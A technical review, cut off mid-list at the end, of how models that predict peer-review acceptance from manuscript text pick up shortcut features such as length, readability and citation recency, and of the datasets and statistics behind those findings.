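# Shortcut features in models that predict paper acceptance from text

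## What acceptance predictors are and what counts as a shortcut

An acceptance predictor is a machine learning model that takes a scientific manuscript, without its reviews, and predicts how peer review will treat it. It outputs either a verdict (accept or reject) or a number, such as the average reviewer score. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, framed the task as estimating the probability that a given set of conferences will accept a draft.

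Interest in such models comes largely from the amount of work reviewing takes. Lin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Automated scholarly paper review*, treat acceptance prediction and scoring as components of a future system that would do a reviewer's whole job. They note that human reviewers struggle to keep up with the number of manuscripts, and that scholarly publications rose from about 3.7 million in 2011 to about 6.7 million in 2020.

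People now propose narrower uses. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, offers a manuscript score from 0 to 100 for triage, where a low score flags a submission for a person to look at again. The score comes from a prompted LLM reviewer, a general language model asked to score papers without being trained on review outcomes. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, use a trained predictor in literature search to rank papers on the right topic higher if they are more likely to pass review. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) uses DeepReviewer, a language model fine-tuned on review data, to compare papers written by several automated research systems. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses a learned judge as a reward model to train another model that proposes research ideas.

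People who use acceptance predictors want to know whether the research is good. The models instead learn which papers committees accept, using any features of the manuscript that correlate with the decision. These may include the strength of the experiments or the word count.

### Where the labels come from

Training requires manuscripts with known outcomes, but rejected manuscripts are hard to get because most conferences and journals publish only what they accept.

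PeerRead, Kang and colleagues' dataset, holds 14,784 papers. Its best source of confirmed rejections is the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, but that part has only 427 papers. Another 2,420 come from NIPS (now NeurIPS), all of them accepted, so a model cannot learn from them what a rejected paper looks like. Two language-processing conferences add 159 papers whose authors and reviewers opted in.

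The remaining 11,778 papers come from arXiv, a public server where researchers post drafts. arXiv keeps no record of rejections, so Kang and colleagues inferred them. They labelled a paper "accepted" if it matched an entry in the proceedings of one of nine target venues. They labelled it "probably-rejected" if it appeared in none of those proceedings, was in one of three relevant computer science categories, had no cross-listing outside computer science, and was posted within a month of one of the venues' submission deadlines, on a day when an accepted paper was also posted. To check the labels, they searched for arXiv papers with an author's comment that mentioned acceptance at a target venue. Of the 364 they found, 352 were already labelled accepted, and only one of the other 12 was mislabelled.

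This is a decent check for missed acceptances, but it cannot show that anyone ever submitted the "probably-rejected" papers to the nine venues. A draft posted in the right month and then sent to a journal counts as a rejection.

Konan and colleagues built two much larger collections. The ICLR one covers submissions from 2020 to 2023, 2025 and 2026. For each paper, they downloaded the last public version from before the "camera-ready" copy, which is prepared for publication after acceptance. They removed author names, affiliations, acknowledgements and code links, and cut everything from the reference list onwards. They left out 2024 because the only public copies of that year's accepted papers are camera-ready ones, whose layout reveals that they were accepted.

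The arXiv collection started from 434,579 machine learning papers. Those whose source files use a known conference's formatting template were kept, recompiled in the anonymous review format and searched for in published proceedings. A paper that uses a conference's template but does not appear in that conference's proceedings is labeled an "implied reject". A template is better evidence of a submission than a posting date, though authors can use a template for a preprint they never submit.

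| Collection | Papers | Accepted | Rejected | How rejection is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, ICLR 2017 | 427 | 172 | 255 | conference record |
| Kang and colleagues, arXiv | 11,778 | 2,891 | 8,887 | inferred from dates and absence in proceedings |
| Konan and colleagues, ICLR | 24,888 | 12,442 | 12,446 | conference record |
| Konan and colleagues, arXiv | 83,656 | 41,828 | 41,828 | inferred from template and absence in proceedings |

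ICLR appears often in this literature because it publishes its rejected submissions on OpenReview, a public platform, along with the reviews, author replies and decisions. Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, count over 36,000 such threads from 2017 to 2025. Yearly submissions rose from fewer than 500 to over 11,600 over that period. NeurIPS and ICML, the other large machine learning conferences, also use OpenReview but mostly release only accepted papers. Georgantas chose ICLR because its rejected submissions are public, and chose the 2026 edition because its decisions came out after the tested model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Because researchers rely on this data, most of what is known about acceptance predictors concerns machine learning papers, and much of it concerns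 ICLR alone.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Conferences reject more papers than they accept, which makes raw accuracy misleading. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions and accepts 300. A program that always outputs "reject" is right 70% of the time. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. A predictor with some skill might correctly label 180 of the 300 accepted papers (60%) and 560 of the 700 rejected ones (80%). It would be right 740 times, for an accuracy of 74%, only four points above the baseline. On a balanced test set, which has equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the same predictor would score 70%, and guessing would score 50%.

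The baseline can vary widely within one dataset. In the test papers of Kang and colleagues, it is 57.6% for ICLR and 92.1% for arXiv's artificial intelligence category, so an accuracy of 93% would be far above the baseline for the ICLR papers but barely above it for the arXiv ones. Konan and colleagues test on balanced sets to avoid this problem.

Accuracy also depends on where a model draws the line between accept and reject, unlike a second measure, AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Say three accepted papers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three rejected papers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The accepted paper scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With the line at 0.5, the model labels four of the six papers correctly.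 If we halve every score, the model rejects all six and its accuracy falls to 50%, but the AUC stays the same because the order of the papers has not changed.

Georgantas reports an AUC of 0.82 on 300 ICLR submissions, which means that in about 82 of 100 pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper scored higher. The sample had 150 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 50 chosen for talks, while the conference accepted 27.4% of submissions. Georgantas deliberately sampled many papers chosen for talks, which are usually further from the borderline than other accepted papers, so the AUC is probably somewhat higher than it would be on a random sample of submissions.

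No legitimate predictor can get near 100% accuracy, because committees disagree with each other. NeurIPS has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Konan and colleagues use this disagreement to estimate a rough ceiling on accuracy. They assume that each paper has a probability *p* of being accepted by a committee, so two independent committees disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The experiment they used had an acceptance rate of about 26% and a disagreement rate of about 23%, so the average of *p* is 0.26 and the average of *p*² is (0.52 − 0.23)/2, or 0.145. They fitted a smooth distribution to these two averages and calculated that a predictor that knew every paper's *p* exactly would be right 83.3% of the time at the conference's own acceptance rate and 80.2% of the time on a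 balanced test set.

This is a loose estimate from one experiment, and Konan and colleagues treat it as a soft reference point. It is still useful for identifying suspicious results. A predictor that scores 95% on a balanced test, for example, is probably relying on something other than what the reviewers were judging.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its best-known examples, a network that seemed to recognise cows in images failed when the cow stood on a beach, because it had learned to detect grass. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify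 the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

They also built a toy case that shows why such failures stay hidden. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of test pictures from the same source would have distinguished them.

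Researchers usually test an acceptance predictor on a random slice held back from the collection that supplied its training papers. Kang and colleagues hold back 5% for testing and Konan and colleagues 10%. If accepted papers in the collection are longer for some reason unrelated to research quality, they are longer in the held-back slice too, and a model that only counts words will appear to measure that quality.

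Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Everyone agrees that a cow detector should detect cows, but an acceptance predictor can have different aims, and as Geirhos and colleagues note, which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. If committees like long papers, length is a legitimate input for forecasting their decisions but a shortcut for measuring the quality of the research. This report takes the aim to be measuring quality, so a shortcut feature here is one that predicts the label in the training data but is not the quality the model is meant to measure.

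### Three ways that length could predict acceptance

Paper length is the obvious example of a surface feature, a property that anyone can measure without judging the research. When Konan and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to several dozen countable features, length had the largest weight in both collections, +0.47 for ICLR and +0.48 for arXiv. These weights are standardised coefficients, which give the change in the log-odds of acceptance when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay fixed. A weight of +0.47 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 62%. Longer papers might do better for at least three reasons, and the weight alone does not show which is correct.

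One is a dataset leak, a shortcut that the researchers created when they assembled the data and that the reviewers never saw. ICLR in 2025 allowed ten pages at submission and eleven in the revised and final versions. A collection that pairs final copies of accepted papers with submitted copies of rejected ones would make accepted papers longer, for a reason that has nothing to do with review. Konan and colleagues closed this gap in their ICLR collection by taking both classes from the same stage. Their arXiv collection is less secure on this point, since authors often uploaded the accepted papers after review and may have added material by then. (Kang and colleagues used the first arXiv version of every paper, which lowers this risk.)

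Length could also be a quality proxy, a surface feature that correlates with acceptance because better papers tend to have it. Authors who ran more experiments or proved more theorems need more room to report them. Reviewers would then be responding to the experiments and theorems rather than to the length.

Length could instead be a reviewer-swaying feature, one that influences reviewers regardless of the work's quality. A long paper may look thorough to a tired reviewer with five others to read.

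If four pages of empty repetition are added to a paper and the research stays the same, a predictor that relies on length will give the paper a higher score. Real reviewers will be unmoved or annoyed if length is a proxy for quality, but the padding will improve the paper's chances if length itself sways them.

Leaks and quality proxies are problems for different reasons when the goal is to measure quality. A leak is useless outside the dataset because new submissions all arrive at the same stage of preparation, so the reported accuracy overstates how well the model would do on them. A quality proxy carries some information, and it may work well enough for ranking papers whose authors never knew about the predictor. It stops working once somebody has a reason to exploit it, such as an author facing automated triage or a model trained with the predictor's score as its reward, because padding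 a paper takes much less work than running experiments.

A feature that sways reviewers is the hardest to catch because the reviewers' bias is in the labels. The predictor still forecasts decisions correctly on new papers, even padded ones, so it passes every test that compares it with real decisions. A conference that used such a predictor for triage would apply that bias to every submission, and the accuracy figures would not show it.

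One can seldom tell from submission records whether a feature predicts acceptance because it reflects quality or because it sways reviewers. Kang and colleagues found that their models, though too simple to assess research, still beat the majority baseline. They took this as a sign that some features either go with strong papers or bias reviewers. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied over 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that clearer writing and balanced visual presentation go with higher acceptance. They conclude that factors beyond scientific novelty shape the outcome. That may be right, but people who write clearly may also do more careful research, which would produce the same correlation.

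All three explanations can also be true at once, and then a weight like +0.47 is a sum of parts that no regression on the same records can separate. Finding the leak requires checking which version of each paper went into the dataset. Separating the other two explanations requires an experiment that changes a paper's length, keeps its results fixed, and observes how reviewers respond.

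## Classifiers built on countable features

The simplest acceptance predictors work from counts. A script turns each manuscript into a row of numbers, such as word count, number of equations and whether it has an appendix (1 or 0), and a standard statistical model learns which rows tend to belong to accepted papers. These classifiers are weak but easy to inspect, because a researcher chose every input and can check how the model uses it.

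Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of acceptance. Suppose a model gives length a weight of +0.5 and mentions of an appendix a weight of +0.2, with both features rescaled so that 0 is the average paper and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A paper that is one standard deviation longer than average, but mentions an appendix two standard deviations less often, gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.1. That sum is the log-odds of acceptance, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 52%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known decisions as closely as possible.

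Researchers can read such a model's weights directly, as standardised coefficients. They can also run an ablation, in which they remove one feature, retrain the model and measure how far its test accuracy falls. Ablation works for any kind of model, but it does not show whether a feature counts for or against a paper, and it understates the importance of features that have substitutes. For example, if a model loses the word count but keeps the sentence count, its accuracy will barely change.

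### The PeerRead ablation

Kang and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2018, along with the PeerRead dataset. They computed 22 coarse features per paper, including title length, the numbers of authors and references, and whether the abstract contained words such as "deep", "neural" or "novel". They added features that recorded which words appeared in the abstract. They tried eight kinds of classifier, tuned their settings on the training papers, and reported the best result for ICLR 2017 and for each of three arXiv categories.

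| Test papers | Majority baseline | Best classifier | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | 57.6% | 65.3% | 7.7 |
| arXiv, computation and language | 68.9% | 75.7% | 6.8 |
| arXiv, machine learning | 67.9% | 70.7% | 2.8 |
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | 92.1% | 92.6% | 0.5 |

For the ablation, they removed one feature at a time from the best model and listed the six features whose removal lowered accuracy the most on each source. On arXiv, they used a single model for all three categories, which scored 79.1%. Always answering "reject" would score about 75% on the arXiv collection as a whole.

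| Removed, ICLR 2017 | Points lost | Removed, arXiv | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix (present or not) | 5.4 | Average length of text before a citation | 1.4 |
| Number of theorems | 3.8 | Number of unique words | 1.1 |
| Number of equations | 3.8 | Number of theorems | 1.0 |
| Average length of text before a citation | 3.8 | "Neural" in the abstract | 1.0 |
| "State of the art" in the abstract | 3.5 | Number of citations in the text | 1.0 |
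| Number of references from the last five years | 2.5 | Length of the title | 1.0 |

An author could change most of these features in an afternoon without altering the research. Only the theorem count and the length of text before a citation appear on both lists. The appendix, which mattered most on ICLR, made a difference of at most one point on arXiv.

### How many papers are behind the drops

The ICLR figures come from very few test papers. Kang and colleagues describe holding back 5% of papers for testing, which would be about 21 of the 427 ICLR papers. The released test set is somewhat larger. In *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?*, Fytas, Rizos and Specia (2021) counted 38 test papers (15 accepted and 23 rejected), along with 349 training and 40 validation papers.

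With 38 test papers, each paper accounts for 2.6 points of accuracy, so the 5.4-point drop for the appendix corresponds to about two papers and the 2.5-point drop for recent references to about one. With 21 test papers, the appendix drop would correspond to about one paper.

The published percentages do not fit either count. Always answering "reject" would score 60.5% on the 38 papers, not 57.6%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 38 or 21 gives 57.6% or 65.3%. Kang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different split from the one they released. If the test set was anywhere near this small, the ranking of features is unreliable, because the standard error of a 65.3% accuracy on 38 papers is 7.7 points, the same as the gain over the baseline. If the full and reduced models disagreed on only two papers, the full model would be right on both one time in four even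 if the appendix feature were useless.

The six ICLR drops add up to 22.8 points, three times the whole model's gain over the baseline. This could happen if the features only work in combination, but noise is a simpler explanation. Kang and colleagues also listed the six largest drops out of more than 22 features, and the largest of many noisy numbers will look impressive.

The arXiv ablation is more reliable. The test set is 5% of 11,778 papers, or about 589, so a one-point drop in accuracy is about six papers. Even so, if two models disagreed on 30 papers, a net loss of six would mean an 18 to 12 split, and a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 30 flips about 18% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that crude features carry some signal, since the best classifier beat the baseline on all four sources, but it is poor evidence about which features matter most.

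### A larger probe in 2026

Konan and colleagues repeated the exercise on far more papers before training their neural models. They fitted separate logistic regressions to their ICLR and arXiv collections, using 60 features that a script can compute from the text. They left out page counts, which were not comparable between the two collections, and anything that would identify the source, such as venue labels and author names.

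The models reached 61.1% accuracy on ICLR and 62.5% on arXiv, against 50% for guessing on these balanced collections. The ICLR test split has about 2,500 papers, so the standard error is about one point, many times smaller than the gain over guessing. Konan and colleagues correctly conclude that simple structural features do not cleanly separate accepted papers from rejected ones, and their neural models, which take in the whole paper, do several points better. Still, a gain of 11 or 12 points is large for models that use only countable features.

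Most of that gain could come from length alone. The weight on length is about twice the next largest weight in both collections. If length followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the other 59 features, a model that used only length, with a weight of 0.47, would be right about 59% of the time on a balanced test set. Length is related to other features, so 59% is only a rough estimate.

The weight on length applies to the logarithm of the word count, so going from 2,000 words to 4,000 counts as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. The script reads only the first 80,000 characters, very roughly 12,000 words, so later text doesn't add to the count.

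After length, the features most strongly associated with acceptance differ between the two collections. On ICLR they are the number of sentences in the abstract (+0.23), vocabulary variety (+0.21) and figure references per page (+0.18). On arXiv they are density of mathematical notation (+0.19) and whether the paper contains the word "ablation" (+0.14). Long sentences are associated with rejection in both (−0.18 on ICLR and −0.24 on arXiv).

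### The same cues in 2018 and 2026

Ablation drops and regression weights are different quantities, so their sizes are not comparable, but they can still show whether the cues that stood out in 2018 also stand out in the larger data. In the table below, a dash means the feature was not among the six largest drops.

| Cue | 2018 measure | Points lost, ICLR 2017 | Points lost, arXiv | 2026 measure | Weight, ICLR | Weight, arXiv |
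|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | unique words | – | 1.1 | words (logarithm) | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Appendix | present or not | 5.4 | – | mentions per page | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Equations | number | 3.8 | – | references to equations per page | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Theorems | number | 3.8 | 1.0 | words such as "Theorem" and "Proof" | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Citations | number in the text | – | 1.0 | number of years in the text | +0.10 | −0.01 |
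| Recent citations | number from the last five years | 2.5 | – | share of years from 2024 onwards | +0.09 | −0.15 |

Kang and colleagues did not include word count as a feature. Longer papers usually have more equations and theorems, and more often have an appendix, so each of these could have stood in for length in 2018. Konan and colleagues included length as a separate feature and divided many of the other counts by the number of pages. In their results, the appendix had about a quarter of the weight of length, and references to equations had none. These weights could differ from the 2018 ones even if reviewers' habits had not changed.

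This explanation does not account for the size of the 2018 drops. If the equation count were only a substitute for length, removing it should have reduced performance only slightly, because the theorem count and the appendix flag could still stand in for length. The tiny test set remains the more likely reason for the large drops.

The near-zero weight on equation references is also misleading, because the 2026 probe counts them twice, once on their own and once in cross-references per page. The second feature covers references to figures, tables, sections, appendices and equations, and it has a positive weight in both collections (+0.08 and +0.11). The weight of about zero therefore means only that equation references add nothing beyond what any cross-reference adds. Mathematical notation per thousand words measures more directly how mathematical a paper is, and its weights are +0.06 on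 ICLR and +0.19 on arXiv. The link between mathematics and acceptance that Kang and colleagues reported may well be real, at least on arXiv.

The appendix features also differ. Konan and colleagues cut the text at the reference list, which removes any appendix that follows it. Their feature therefore counts how often the main text refers to an appendix, and an author can raise that count by adding "see Appendix A" a few more times.

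### Recent citations and the year of submission

The share of recent citations has a positive weight on ICLR (+0.09) and a negative weight on arXiv (−0.15). With this many papers, a typical weight has a standard error of around 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It may instead come from how the feature treats time.

The script collects every four-digit number from 1990 to 2026 in the text and computes the share that are 2024 or later. The cutoff is the same for every paper, so a paper written in 2021 scores zero even if its references were up to date, while a paper from 2026 can score high with an ordinary bibliography. The feature therefore partly measures when the paper was written.

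That does little harm in the ICLR collection, where the year alone cannot predict the decision because each year has equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The weight must come mostly from the 2025 and 2026 submissions, about two thirds of the collection, because earlier papers had almost nothing from 2024 to cite. Among those submissions, accepted papers cite somewhat newer work. Their authors may have compared their methods with newer ones or added references that reviewers asked for, since the collection uses versions from after the authors' replies.

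Konan and colleagues did not balance the arXiv collection by year. They had upload dates for the implied rejects but conference years for the accepted papers, so the two classes had no common type of date. An uneven mix of years can reverse the sign of a feature's association with acceptance. Suppose a collection has 800 accepted and 400 rejected papers from 2021, and 200 accepted and 600 rejected papers from 2025. The share of recent citations is 0% in all the 2021 papers. In the 2025 papers, it averages 30% for accepted papers and 25% for rejected ones. The average for accepted papers is never lower than that for rejected papers from the same year, but over the whole collection it is 6% for accepted papers and 15% for rejected ones. A model that does not know the year would learn to associate recent citations with rejection.

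The real arXiv collection could plausibly lean this way because authors often resubmit rejected papers to later conferences. A paper from 2021 has had years to appear in some proceedings, while one from 2025 may still be under review for its second or third conference and would count as an implied reject in the meantime. If so, the negative weight reflects a dataset leak and is not evidence of what reviewers think of recent references. Refitting the arXiv model with the year as an extra feature, or on papers from a single year, would test this.

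Year is probably only part of the explanation, because the feature is also noisier on arXiv. ICLR papers cite by author and year, so the years appear in the text. Many computer vision papers, which make up a large part of the arXiv collection, cite by bracketed number, so their years appear only in the reference list, which Konan and colleagues removed. In those papers the script may mostly find dataset names and round numbers such as "2000 steps".

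Measuring how recent references are relative to each paper's date avoids the cutoff problem. Kang and colleagues counted references from the five years before submission, and Jung and colleagues used the average age of a paper's references in their study of how ICLR decisions relate to such features.

### Writing style in conference and workshop papers

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *What do writing features tell us about AI papers?*, tried to measure how a paper is written, independent of its content. Their features include grammatical errors, reading difficulty, sentence length, the share of sentences in the active voice, the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and how poorly a small language model predicts the start of each sentence. They began with 85 features and kept 74. They dropped eight near-duplicate measures of vocabulary and three measures of length, which a classifier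 could use as a shortcut because conferences and workshops have different page limits.

Because most rejected papers are not public, one study instead predicted whether a paper appeared at a leading conference or belonged to a lower group of workshop papers and general arXiv papers. It covered nine conferences, including ACL in language processing and CVPR in computer vision. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of papers labelled "conference" that really are) and recall (the share of conference papers the model finds), ranged from 0.59 for NeurIPS to 0.90 for CVPR.

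These scores look much better than the 61% and 62% of the 2026 probe, but they use a different scale, F1, and come from the easier task of telling workshop papers from conference papers, rather than rejected submissions from accepted ones. The F1 score that guessing can achieve also depends on the mix of papers. If F1 is calculated for the conference class, always answering "conference" scores 0.67 when half the papers are conference papers and 0.89 when 80% are. Scores for different conferences are therefore hard to compare without knowing each one's mix.

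Zhu and colleagues compared classifiers trained on writing features with classifiers trained on word frequencies, which mostly reflect a paper's topic. The word-frequency classifiers did far better for ICML, AAAI and EMNLP but worse for CVPR and NAACL, so style alone can be enough to sort papers by venue in some fields. The writing features predicted yearly citation counts no better than always guessing the average. Word frequencies did not clearly beat that guess either, so the writing features may have failed because citations are hard to predict.

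Zhu and colleagues then took the five most useful features for each conference, 45 in all, and estimated how much changing each one would affect the outcome. Only 10 of the 45 estimates were statistically significant, and some had the opposite sign to the observed association. For ACL and AAAI, papers that were harder to read were slightly less likely to be conference papers, but the estimated effect of difficulty was positive. For NeurIPS, the association was positive and the estimated effect was negative.

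They attribute this to dependence among the 74 features, which their method assumed were independent. For example, a writer who shortens sentences also changes the reading difficulty and the mix of parts of speech.

### Why single weights are unreliable

When two features rise and fall together, a problem statisticians call collinearity, the data can show their combined contribution to a prediction but provide little information about each one's separate contribution. Suppose a model includes title length in words and in characters. For most papers, a weight of −0.10 on one and 0 on the other gives nearly the same predictions as −0.05 on each, or −0.20 on one and +0.10 on the other. Small differences in the training papers determine which weights the model learns.

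The 2026 probe measures title length in both characters and words. On ICLR, the weight is −0.07 for characters and −0.03 for words. On arXiv, the weights are +0.01 and −0.09. The two weights add up to −0.10 on ICLR and −0.08 on arXiv, which suggests that short titles are weakly associated with acceptance in both. The character weights alone would suggest that long titles hurt at ICLR but not on arXiv.

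In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of *r* between two features multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − *r*²), and logistic regression behaves similarly. The standard error is 2.3 times larger at a correlation of 0.9 and about seven times larger at 0.99. Adding papers to the dataset reduces this error, but what each weight means remains ambiguous.

The probe's three features for abstracts show this ambiguity. On ICLR, the number of sentences has a weight of +0.23, the number of words −0.14 and the average sentence length +0.12. Taken separately, the weights seem to favor an abstract with many sentences, long sentences and few words, which is impossible because the number of words is the number of sentences times their average length. Adding a typical sentence raises both the sentence count and the word count, so most of the apparent benefit cancels out.

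A feature can also seem important because it correlates with something the model does not measure. Fytas and colleagues found this in models that predict outcomes from the text of reviews. Technical words such as "gan" (a kind of image-generating network) ranked among the most important, and they argue that this is because papers on some subjects have better chances than others. When they controlled for subject, using the abstract as a proxy, several technical terms dropped out of one model's top 50 words. The flag for "neural" in the 2018 arXiv ablation may be a similar case, since that collection covers 2007 to 2017, when neural networks went from a minority interest to the centre of the field.

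Removing whole groups of related features shows what a model relies on more reliably than removing features one by one. In *Can machine learning algorithms predict publication outcomes?*, Koneru, Wei and colleagues predicted whether a journal or other reviewed venue would publish each of 5,302 COVID-19 preprints within a year. They used 30 features in six groups, including authorship, statistics, early popularity online and references. Their better model scored 0.674 on F1 averaged over the two classes. Removing the reference features clearly hurt performance, while removing any other group made little difference.

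The reading score of the abstract had the strongest correlation with publication of any single feature (−0.23), ahead of the number of references (0.15), yet the models did about as well without the group of features that contained it. Koneru and colleagues suggest that the remaining features made up for the loss. An ablation therefore cannot show that a feature is irrelevant.

Deleting a suspicious feature may not remove a shortcut, because other features can be correlated with it. Zhu and colleagues dropped their length measures so that classifiers could not exploit page limits, and the scores almost never changed significantly. The remaining 74 features included the number of grammatical errors in the body and the total number of works cited, which both increase with paper length.

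## Statistics on submissions and review decisions

Comparing properties of submissions directly with their review scores and decisions, without a classifier, can show whether a cue comes from the classifier or from the human decisions it imitates. If the cue still correlates with acceptance, the pattern exists in the human decisions, but the correlation alone does not show whether reviewers responded to the cue.

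### Tables, equations and references at ICLR

Jung and colleagues compared features of 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 with their scores and decisions. For visual elements and references, they used scores that ICLR reviewers gave only in some years, namely technical and empirical novelty in 2022 and 2023 and contribution in 2025. They report Spearman correlations, which show how similarly two measures rank the papers, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (same order).

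| Feature | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | −0.035 | +0.104 | +0.093 |
| Number of figures | −0.063 | +0.076 | −0.013 |
| Number of equations | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.054 |
| Average age of references | +0.042 | −0.090 | – |
| Share of references from the last two years | −0.009 | +0.085 | – |

These correlations are all small. Even for the largest, between number of tables and empirical novelty, the ranking by tables accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking by score. With thousands of papers, a correlation of 0.03 can be statistically significant but useless for judging any one paper.

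The correlations are what one would expect if reviewers were responding to the research, but they would look much the same if full tables and recent references simply made a good impression. Papers with many experiments need more tables, and reviewers should credit them for empirical findings. Papers that compare their method with current ones have to cite recent work.

In the same study, papers that authors uploaded earlier before the deadline were slightly more likely to be accepted (correlation +0.050). Jung and colleagues suggest that timing itself can influence the evaluation. It seems more likely that well-organised authors both finish early and write better papers, since reviewers have little reason to care when a paper was uploaded. If so, a correlation about as large as the one between equations and contribution can arise without any reviewer responding to the feature.

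Code and data have a larger association with acceptance. Committees accepted 43.96% of submissions that came with code, data or other supplementary material, and 32.54% of those without. Jung and colleagues call such material a decisive trust signal for reviewers. Their regression gives an odds ratio of 1.63, the same as the ratio calculated directly from the two percentages, so it does not adjust for other factors. Many theoretical papers have no code to share, and authors whose code is ready by the deadline may also have finished their experiments properly.

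The acceptance rate in this dataset ranged from 31% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. If more authors attached code in the later years, the higher rates in those years would look like a benefit of sharing code.

The dataset also leaves out withdrawn papers. It has 8,629 submissions for 2025, while ICLR received over 11,600 that year. Authors often withdraw after poor reviews, so many of the weakest papers are probably missing. Leaving out withdrawn papers raises the acceptance rate, and it could strengthen or weaken any of the correlations, depending on those papers' features.

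### Does difficult writing help?

Researchers disagree about the direction of the association between writing style and acceptance. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2021), in *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review*, examined the titles, abstracts and introductions of papers in PeerRead. Accepted papers were harder to read than rejected ones on two standard formulas, one based on syllables per word and words per sentence, the other on words per sentence and the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Accepted papers also contained more jargon, and their words were rarer in everyday English, more abstract and typically learned at a later age. Their titles, abstracts and introductions were shorter.

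Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière checked whether language background explained the readability result by separating papers with at least one American university email address from the rest. Both groups showed the same pattern, as did most sources within PeerRead, although the vocabulary differences did not appear in the small ICLR set.

A paper's subject is a more serious rival explanation for the link between AI jargon and acceptance. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière built their list of AI jargon from three online glossaries, two of which cover machine learning and deep learning, so a paper about neural networks will score high on it regardless of its writing style. They found that words related to neural networks were associated with acceptance, while words related to logic and symbolic processing were associated with rejection. In the arXiv part of the data, 36% of the papers in the machine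 learning category count as accepted, compared with 10% in the artificial intelligence category.

Jung and colleagues found almost no link between readability and acceptance at ICLR from 2017 to 2023. The Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and a larger share of long words, had a correlation of −0.034 with acceptance, so easier papers did very slightly better. In 2024 and 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, this correlation was +0.158, and the correlation between words per sentence and acceptance went from −0.005 to −0.166. In the later years, accepted papers therefore had shorter sentences on average than rejected ones but were harder to read, because they used a larger share of long words. Jung and colleagues describe the favoured style as professional but concise.

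They attribute the change partly to reviewers who now value brevity. Another reason may be the use of camera-ready copies for papers accepted in 2024, since about 40% of the later group comes from that year. If authors polished and tightened their papers after acceptance, the edits would create a difference in style that no reviewer saw.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of language model use, but a lower chance among those probably written with a language model. They identified the second group by comparing the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

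| Papers | Harder writing goes with |
|---|---|
| PeerRead papers, 2007 to 2017 (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière) | acceptance |
| ICLR 2017 to 2023 (Jung and colleagues) | rejection, very weakly |
| ICLR 2024 and 2025 (Jung and colleagues) | acceptance |
| Preprints from 2023 and 2024, no sign of a language model (Kusumegi and colleagues) | publication |
| Preprints from 2023 and 2024, signs of a language model (Kusumegi and colleagues) | no publication |

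Kusumegi and colleagues attribute their result to effort. Precise, complex prose used to require care and command of a topic, so it carried some information about the research, but language models made it easy to produce. Their data do not establish this, since authors chose whether to use a language model, and weaker or more rushed authors may have done so more often. Still, if reviewers simply liked complex prose, one would expect them to like it in papers written with or without a language model. The difference between the two groups fits a proxy for quality that stopped working when complex prose became easy to write. An acceptance predictor trained only on older papers would still favor such prose.

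### Separating a word from its subject

A paper's subject is a confounder, a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome and so links them even if neither affects the other. Subject may explain why the word "gan" ranked so high in the review classifiers of Fytas and colleagues. Leading researchers, who get more papers published, may have been working on GANs, a type of image-generating network, at the time. A reviewer's use of "gan" would then reflect the paper's subject without influencing the verdict.

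To remove such words, Fytas and colleagues adapted a method called deep residualisation, which produces a "deconfounded" list of words. They trained a single network in the following way:

1. One part reads the paper's abstract and predicts whether the reviewer recommended acceptance. The abstract reveals the subject, so this prediction absorbs whatever advantage or disadvantage the subject brings.
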